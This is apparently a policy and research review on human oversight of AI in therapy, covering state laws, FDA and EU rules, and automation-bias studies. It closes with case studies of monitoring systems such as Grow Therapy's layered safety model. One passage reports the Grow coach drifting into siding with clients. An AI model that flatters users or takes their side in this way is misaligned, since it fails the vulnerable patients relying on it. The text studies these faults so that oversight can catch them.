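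In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. Suppose the psychiatrists at Ruth's hospital detain nearly everyone above a certain risk score. By the same reasoning, the score might count as the decision even though a psychiatrist signs every form. A court might not extend a ruling about loans to such a different setting. But the approach has an advantage over most American statutes, because it depends on how reviewers use the software's output and not only on whether there is a reviewer.

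### Disclosure and consent

Illinois requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to support a session they record or transcribe. The therapist must tell the client what the AI is for, and a line in general terms of use is not enough. SB 903 would have allowed spoken consent and clarified that patients who refused consent would keep their right to care.

Utah relies on disclosure more than any other state. Quartz (2026) describes the state's HB 452 as a bet on disclosure over a ban. Companies may offer mental health chatbots if they make clear that the chatbots are software and keep what users tell them private. Telling users that they are talking to software largely answers Montemayor and colleagues' objection that a patient who believes a human is writing has been manipulated. But it doesn't improve the advice, so Anna could know that her diet plan came from software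 and still end up in hospital.

Human review can also reduce what patients are told. Since 2025 California has required clinics to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, and to explain how to reach a person. A clinic can omit the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The statute doesn't define how careful the reading has to be, so patients may get no sign that software wrote a message that a professional only glanced at.

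Some laws also cover how companies handle what users tell a chatbot. AB 1979 makes companies that market health chatbots follow California's medical confidentiality law. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't advertised for health falls outside the definition, even if thousands of people use it to talk about their depression. Colorado has a narrower rule that bars chatbots from implying that medical privacy law protects what users tell them.

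### What has to happen in a crisis

Route Fifty reports that New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of possible self-harm and refer the user to crisis hotlines. California passed a similar requirement in 2025. A company can comply with either law using software alone, because the duty ends with a referral and a person becomes involved only if the user calls the hotline.

In some states, by contrast, a therapist may break the law by using AI to notice a crisis. Suppose a therapist in Illinois wants software to read the messages her clients send between sessions and alert her if a client sounds suicidal. She would decide how to respond, but the software would have to detect a client's mental state, and she is not allowed to use AI for that even if she reviews every alert. Nevada similarly bars school staff from giving AI a student's words and asking whether the student is in crisis,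 according to Quartz.

Models using hospital records have sometimes predicted suicide better than clinicians. This evidence doesn't support the assumption behind these bans, that software is bad at the task and people are good at it. A false alert that goes only to the therapist also does very little harm. A ban on acting on such alerts without involving the therapist would address most of the danger and still let her receive the warning.

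SB 903 had a milder form of the same difficulty. It would have let AI give someone a standard questionnaire, score it and send it to a professional, but the AI could not have used the answers to judge how urgent the case was without the professional's approval. If a man reported at two in the morning that he thought about suicide nearly every day, the software could have forwarded his answers but not moved them to the top of the list. It could still have suggested that he talk to a professional if he told it about a serious problem.

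None of these laws sets a limit on false alarms or missed cases. An operator might claim to comply whether its chatbot gives a hotline number to every sad teenager or only in response to the most explicit threats.

### Duties on the maker

Other rules apply to the companies that build the software. In the United States, their most important regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell medical devices, including software meant to diagnose or treat illness.

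The FDA has not authorised a language model to give therapy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has cleared simpler therapy apps, such as Rejoyn in 2024, which gives adults with depression a set programme of lessons and exercises alongside their medication. The exception in SB 903 for federally authorised chatbots would therefore have covered no language model when the legislature passed the bill.

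In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. The committee discussed a hypothetical language model that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription. According to Mondaq, the experts wanted the agency to distinguish products that people buy for themselves from those used under clinical oversight, and to draw a clearer line between medical devices and general wellness products. A company can often keep its product on the wellness side through careful wording, and Anna would probably not notice the difference.

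The FDA followed this with a discussion paper in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk on a grid, based on what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains how to fill in a sleep diary would rank low on both, while software that decided without a clinician whether Ruth could go home would rank very high on both.

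The grid is better than a single rule for all AI because it treats independence and danger separately. But Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

The paper also proposes testing software by competencies, as Eglovitch (2026) describes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This approach is based on medical training, in which doctors have to show particular skills before they work with less supervision. For therapy, the tests would need to cover whole courses of treatment, as would the exams in Bergman's licensing scheme.

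Many therapy products run on another company's language model, which that company may change. The FDA expects the maker of the finished product to evaluate it and asks how the maker should detect such changes. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Patients would then bear some of the risk from faults that weren't found before sale.

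The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not currently binding. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, since key guidance on earlier kinds of AI took years to follow a similar paper from 2019.

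Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Under Article 26, a hospital using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

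The EU AI Act's oversight requirement comes closer to meaningful oversight than anything in the American statutes. It still doesn't specify how much time the overseer gets, and research on forensic experts suggests that being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act usually requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for psychiatric decisions.

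Software for treating or diagnosing patients usually counts as high-risk in the EU if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Most software that guides treatment meets this condition. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use is not a medical device, even if people use it as a therapist. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for emergency triage of patients, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A month later it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, which would make it less certain that Article 14 applies directly to therapy software.

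Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a new framework. The commission's remit includes how manufacturers, health services and clinicians should share responsibility.

American states have put some duties on makers too. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September. Companies that run companion chatbots for minors will need independent child safety audits, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Utah's HB 452 instead offers a chatbot company a legal defence if it keeps to a written safety policy, which must involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the product. These therapists don't see individual patients' conversations,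 but they may be able to remove a fault before it reaches any patient.

### How long, how well and with what information

The Act requires the Illinois therapist to review and approve an AI treatment plan, but it doesn't define review or approval. She might spend half an hour comparing the plan with her own notes, or she might read it in 20 seconds between two clients and click a button. She has "full responsibility" for the output either way, so she may face consequences for a mistake, but nothing in the Act makes the careful review more likely than the quick one.

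The Act also doesn't specify what she has to look at. If she conducted the session herself, she can notice that the plan ignores how Anna avoided talking about dinner. But if she works from an AI summary of a colleague's session, the same system may have left this out of both the summary and the plan. Nevada's duty to check AI paperwork raises the same question, because she can check a summary for mistakes only if she has something to compare it with.

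Lawmakers have been much more exact about other kinds of checking. In 1987 American newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, and Congress tightened the law the following year. The resulting federal rules let one person examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours and require at least eight hours for that many, or nearly five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that staff judged normal, which gives it some idea of what they miss.

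A psychologist who approves 200 chatbot conversations a day has no comparable protection, and neither do the patients. Utah's prescribing pilots specify how many renewals a clinician checks, but this is unusual. Elsewhere, after someone had been harmed, a court would have to decide whether two minutes per conversation was reasonable. Few professionals have reviewed AI therapy long enough to establish a custom.

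## When human review catches errors and when it does not

A court deciding whether two minutes was enough time to review each conversation could draw on decades of research into how people check machines. Most of that research comes from radar monitoring, radiology and general medicine, and very little from mental health care. It can therefore show how reviewers tend to fail, but not how often a psychologist would miss a dangerous reply in a therapy chat.

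A reviewer needs five things to correct an AI system reliably. She needs the competence to recognise a bad output, which includes knowing what mistakes the system tends to make. She also needs information that didn't come from the system, enough time, and the authority to change what happens to the patient. Finally, she must be able to use that authority without negative consequences for herself.

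Suppose two psychologists each review the same AI-drafted plan for Anna. The first has 200 plans to approve that day and sees only the plan and the AI's summary. She must justify any rejection in writing, and her manager gets a weekly list of the slowest reviewers. The plan's targets and food diary would suit most people who want to eat healthier, so she approves it. The second psychologist has 20 minutes and reads the whole conversation, in which Anna changes the subject whenever meals come up. She can hold the plan back and phone Anna, and nobody counts rejections against her. She has a fair chance of finding the problem, though she may still miss it. If she misses it and approves the plan, her record will look the same as the first psychologist's, because both show only that a licensed professional approved the plan.

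### What review does to the error rate

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly changes a share *f* of the outputs that were right. The share of outputs that are wrong after her review is:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

An AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. If a reviewer corrects half of these errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, she removes 100 errors and adds 98. Reviewing all 10,000 outputs therefore reduces the total from 200 errors to 198, and the error rate from 2% to 1.98%.

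| Situation | AI's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.98% |
| Reviewer catches more errors | 2% | 90% | 1% | 1.18% |
| Reviewer spoils fewer correct outputs | 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| Both improvements | 2% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Much worse AI | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |
| Better AI | 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 1.2% |

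Review lowers the error rate only if *e* × *d* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right outputs the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to change a right one. A reviewer who nearly halves the errors of a bad system can therefore more than double those of a very good one.

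The formula gives every error equal weight, although some errors are more serious than others. If a psychologist stops Anna's diet plan and needlessly rewrites someone else's sleep schedule, the formula shows no net benefit, even though her review did more good than harm. A clinic should therefore apply the formula separately to dangerous errors. It would still need to know *d* and *f*, and few clinics measure either.

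### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he published in 1948. Servicemen sat alone for two hours watching a pointer jump round a blank clock face once a second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The decline disappeared when the men alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Telling them after each double jump whether they had caught it also helped a great deal.

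People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even over short periods. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

So *d* can vary for the same reviewer, and it will probably fall as the AI gets better. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 2 conversations out of 1,000, a psychologist who reads 200 a day will see one about every two and a half days. She may stay alert for longer than Mackworth's servicemen did, because conversations are more interesting than a clock face. But after hundreds of conversations without a serious mistake, she will expect the next one to be fine too.

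### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice from software despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. The paper is about psychologists, but the experiment it relies on tested physicians.

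*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the common expectation that explanations would enable clinicians to catch AI errors. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians had to work out why patients in written cases were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. One biased model leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

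Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these heatmaps sometimes clearly highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly less than the fall without heatmaps.

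That study is now mostly of historical interest, because a language model can explain itself in words and answer questions, but the newer trials are not much more reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted them. The doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

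The doctors in this trial had more than 12 minutes per case, recent training and complete freedom to disagree. The psychologist with 200 approvals a day has much less. But no clinic would knowingly buy a system that is dangerously wrong half the time, so the trial can't show how much harm a real system's errors would do. It does show that training is not enough, as the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy work group also concluded from it.

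A wrong answer is harder to resist when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

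When the model was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest a risk in the source links that Hudon wants in AI summaries of forensic files. A genuine record that only seems to support a conclusion might make an expert less careful.

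Evidence is mixed on whether seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiology advice helped doctors more when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A bare answer or a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference. But in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the reasoning behind a misleading answer did not undo the answer's effect.

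Experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions more consistently, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections, with medical students the most easily misled. These results are a reason to worry about bills like California's SB 903, which would have let interns approve an AI's diagnosis.

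### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

The experiment closest to mental health practice found a different problem. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American prescribers, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Some cases included a recommendation said to come from a machine learning model. Five expert psychopharmacologists had rated each drug for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

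The prescribers scored 0.357 without any recommendation. A wrong recommendation lowered their score to 0.299, or to 0.262 when it came with a short list of facts about the patient that had supposedly led to it. A right recommendation raised the score to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

These psychiatrists were misled by bad advice and also ignored most of the good advice. They had been told that each recommendation came from a different model, so they had no chance to learn which to trust. The study also judged their choices against expert opinion, which is a weaker measure than whether patients recovered. But a hospital that guards only against blind approval would overlook the good advice that psychiatrists reject. Prescribers who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended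 drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who were not familiar with it at all, and greater familiarity was associated with lower scores. Dislike of AI may explain some of this. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports that psychiatrists preferred decision support for depression when it came from a human.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A clinician and an AI working together may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from many fields. The combination usually did better than the human alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

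When the human was better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse than the AI's alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people who identified bird species correctly 81% of the time reached 90% with help from an AI that scored 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI also scored 73%, but people who made the final decision with its help scored only 69%, up from 55% on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

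This fits the formula, since someone who is poor at a task will have a low *d* and a high *f*. It is also a problem for laws that require a human to approve AI output. Review helps most on tasks that clinicians do better than the software, but they could have done those tasks themselves. Where the software is better, requiring approval may well lower accuracy.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most work on language models, but later trials with doctors had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested showing doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they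 gave their own. In both cases, doctors did better than with the usual resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Researchers rarely gave people a chance to learn, which is one good reason not to conclude that humans should be removed from these decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the papers behind the meta-analysis and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when people found out afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different studies, so it can't prove that the feedback was the cause.

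The other reason is that reviewing an AI's answer is only one way to combine two opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases from doctors and five AI models. Nobody had to decide whether to overrule a model's confident answer. The mixed groups were the most accurate, probably because people and models make different mistakes.

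### Loss of skill

A reviewer who catches most errors this year may catch fewer in five years if she stops practising her skills. Alves and Alves predicted this for nurses, but the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths that may turn into cancer.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight precancerous growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers hadn't assigned patients at random, and the patients examined without AI afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones.

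*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study, planned in advance, of thirteen Norwegian doctors who did over 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a sizeable growth in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI and afterwards returned roughly to where they started, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller Polish study of only six doctors, found that trainees taught with AI later did better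 colonoscopies.

So loss of skill is possible but far from certain, at least over months. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from noticing that Anna's account of breakfast is too smooth. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether a therapist who lets AI write all her case conceptualisations would lose the habit of forming her own or learn from reading good ones.

### Green's case against oversight rules

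A law that relies on human reviewers may do harm if they often fail. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that they let agencies use risky tools on condition that a person oversees them, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the condition therefore protects hardly anyone, makes flawed tools look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors blame someone else.

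The Dutch probation service defended its risk tools by saying that officers made the decisions, while one of the tools was running on the wrong formulas. Similarly, in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk score calculated by a secret method because a judge would weigh it alongside other factors.

Green would keep a human in the decision. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the tool. The public could then review the agency's justification. He adds that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

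People sometimes catch a machine's errors in real work. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller, so they had information of their own. This finding weakens Green's claim about what people can do, and the staff's situation fits the conditions for meaningful oversight fairly well.

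Defenders of oversight can also reply that catching errors isn't the reviewer's only job. Ruth is entitled to reasons for her detention from someone who can change the decision, whatever a study of accuracy finds. But a psychiatrist who just defers to a score has no reasons of her own to give, so this reply works only if the psychiatrist has considered the case herself.

In practice, a small clinic can't run trials of its own reviewers, but it could ask the vendor for such trials, just as it relies on drug companies to test drugs. Green seems right about who should have to prove that oversight works, but his argument is weaker if he means that oversight can't be made to work.

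### Designs that improve review

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy work group recommends that psychologists reason independently before they consult AI, which gives them a view of their own to compare with the AI's output.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's rating. In the study, 150 people without legal training read witness testimony about three crimes and rated how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI also rated each defendant, and its rating in the third case was always the opposite of what the testimony suggested. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

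The first group lost this advantage when they then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Few people adopted the AI's rating outright, but many moved to "medium". A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had similar results. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the human should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third person should settle any disagreement. This seems worth the extra work for a decision like Ruth's detention, but for routine notes it would take longer than working without AI.

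Reviewers also do better when they are shown where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from GPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light will also stay green if all three models miss the same error. General warnings may help as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI's bias when classifying invented tissue samples.

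Because real weapons are rare, airport software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. Wolfe's team later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. A clinic could similarly add plans with deliberate errors to a reviewer's queue and intercept any she approves before they reach a patient. If she catches 12 of 30, her *d* is about 40%. No statute currently requires clinics to measure this. Nobody seems to have tested the method with therapists, and reviewers might resent it or learn to recognise the fakes.

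Some direct evidence supports limiting reviewers' caseloads. In a small 2015 experiment, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read scans at their normal pace and then at about twice that speed. Major misses rose from 10% of scans to about 27%. Reviewing 200 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, so the employer would have to hire more reviewers or select the most important conversations for review.

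Finally, a clinic can measure how often reviewers overrule the system. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. A rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, but a higher rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. In the starting case above, the reviewer changes 198 outputs out of 10,000, almost exactly the number the AI got wrong, but nearly half of her changes are mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires someone else to re-examine a sample of the outputs she changed and a sample of those she approved, without knowing which are which.

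## How AI in therapy can be supervised

Re-examining a sample of a reviewer's decisions is only one part of supervising an AI service. A clinic also has to decide who looks at the AI's output, whether they see it before or after the patient does, how much of it they read, and what they can stop. Five systems handle this differently:

| System | Who looks | When | At what | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
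| Therabot, a therapy chatbot in a 2025 trial | Clinicians and researchers | After each message has gone out | Every message | Further harm, by contacting the participant |
| Mo, a French insurer's medical chatbot | A physician | Within 15 minutes | Every reply | A wrong answer going uncorrected |
| AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot | A physician | Live | The whole conversation | The conversation |
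| Grow Therapy's coach | A second language model, the client's therapist and staff reviewers | The model live, people later | The model reads everything, people read alerts and a selection | A conversation, or a client's access |
| Legion Health's prescription renewals (planned) | A clinician | Beforehand for 250 requests, afterwards for 1,000, then by monthly sample | The renewal request | At first the prescription, later only the next one |

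Only Legion's first 250 requests will have a human in the loop. In the other arrangements the human is on the loop, because nobody approves a reply before it goes out, even where staff read every word.

### Reading every message

In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depressed participants' scores on a standard questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating concerns also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average.

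Staff read Therabot's messages after they were sent. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people who had the chatbot. The safety interventions don't necessarily point to a fault in Therabot, since a person at risk needs human help whoever they have been talking to. The 13 corrections cover only the inappropriate replies that staff recognised, and Therabot may have sent others that they missed.

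The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the people watching it, and can't show how participants would have done without that supervision. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, because people on it get no treatment. When the results came out, Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Alan, a French health insurer, uses a similar arrangement for Mo, which gives its members general medical advice. A physician rates each reply within 15 minutes. In a study that Alan's staff published in 2024, Mo handled 298 complete conversations over three weeks. General practitioners rated 95% of them good or excellent and the other 15 or so lower.

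A doctor's review within fifteen minutes is quick enough for a question about a rash, but it might not be for Ruth, who has put medication aside at home. Still, Mo shows that a company can have a doctor look at every reply within that time if it pays for doctors to be on duty.

### Watching live

A clinician who watches the conversation as it happens can react much sooner. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient typed to the AI, called AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at an appointment within the next five days. A physician, whom the patient could not see, watched the patient's screen over a video call.

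The researchers told these physicians to interrupt in four situations:

1. they feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else
2. the conversation was causing the patient significant distress
3. they saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient wrote
4. the patient asked to stop

Nobody had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also a fairly safe group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. The study therefore offers a way to supervise AI therapy but no evidence that such therapy is safe.

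The best part of the method was that the physician stayed on the call after the chat, asked about the patient's concerns and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong. Even if an error was too small to justify an interruption, the physician could still correct it before the patient acted on it. Three other clinicians later rated the conversations, so the researchers could check what the supervising physicians had let through.

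Live supervision takes a clinician at least as long as the conversation, so a therapist who watches a whole session could have conducted it herself. It makes sense in the first weeks of using a new system, or when a therapist wants to see how a client gets on with the system.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Grow Therapy is an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians and offers patients an AI coach to use between sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in ten months. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised these conversations. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is working with the company on other research, so this is largely the company's own account.

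Supervision of the AI coach has three layers. Before release, psychologists wrote its instructions and set its limits. It may help a client practise skills, but it may not diagnose, change a treatment plan, guide someone through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. Staff then tested it on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of his medication than prescribed.

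During each conversation, a language model separate from the AI coach checks the client's messages for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner and medical emergencies. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about it and suggests support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. The therapist can read the conversation and decides whether the client can use the coach again. The therapist can also turn off the coach for any of their clients.

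Afterwards, another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection. They prioritize conversations with safety alerts, read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long ones, and add a random sample of the rest.

Reviewers found two faults this way. The safety model was classifying descriptions of panic as emergencies, which interrupted clients and sent them to crisis lines they didn't need. The company adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. It retained so much of each conversation that its responses gradually came to reflect the client's view, and shortening its memory reduced the problem.

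A therapist who approved replies one at a time would probably have missed both faults. Agreeing that a friend has behaved badly is a good reply in one conversation, but it becomes a fault when the coach does it with thousands of clients, and someone has to compare many conversations to notice. This is the best evidence so far that a human on the loop can improve a mental health service, although Scult and colleagues give no figures for the improvements.

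Human reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the automatic scoring model had flagged as in those it hadn't. That makes flagging useful, but most of the low-quality conversations may still be among those the model didn't flag. Suppose the model flags 1,000 conversations out of 10,000, and reviewers would judge 8% of those and 2% of the others to be low quality. There would be 80 low-quality conversations among the flagged ones and 180 among the rest, so a company that read only the flagged ones would miss about 70% of its low-quality conversations.

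Anna's conversation could easily be among them. An eating disorder she hasn't mentioned isn't on the list of dangers, and an automatic scorer might rate a friendly conversation about meal targets highly. The problem would be noticed only if someone picked the conversation at random or her therapist read it.

Scult and colleagues don't report the most important figure, which is how many crises the safety model failed to detect, although Grow could estimate it from its random sample of unflagged conversations. The figure matters more because the company changed the thresholds to reduce false alarms, which can cause the model to miss more crises. Scult and colleagues write that detection of real danger didn't suffer, but they don't give the rates before and after the change.

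The response to an alert also has weaknesses. A client who reports suicidal thoughts at midnight gets a phone number and loses access to the coach, and her therapist may not see the alert until morning.

### Whether people could read everything

Scult and colleagues reject reviewing every output. They argue that there aren't enough clinicians to do it, and that people who read hundreds of mostly harmless conversations stop noticing the harmful ones.

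The first reason depends on when the review takes place. If a clinician had to approve each reply before the client saw it, one would have to be available even at eleven at night, and the client might wait several minutes for every answer, which would defeat the purpose of the coach. If clinicians read the conversations afterwards, clients would not have to wait. At an assumed five minutes each, reading 352,649 conversations would take about 29,400 hours. A reviewer who reads for 28 hours a week, with the rest of her time for breaks, leave and other work, would read for about 1,220 hours in ten months. Grow would therefore need about 24 full-time reviewers, or roughly one for every thousand clinicians in its network.

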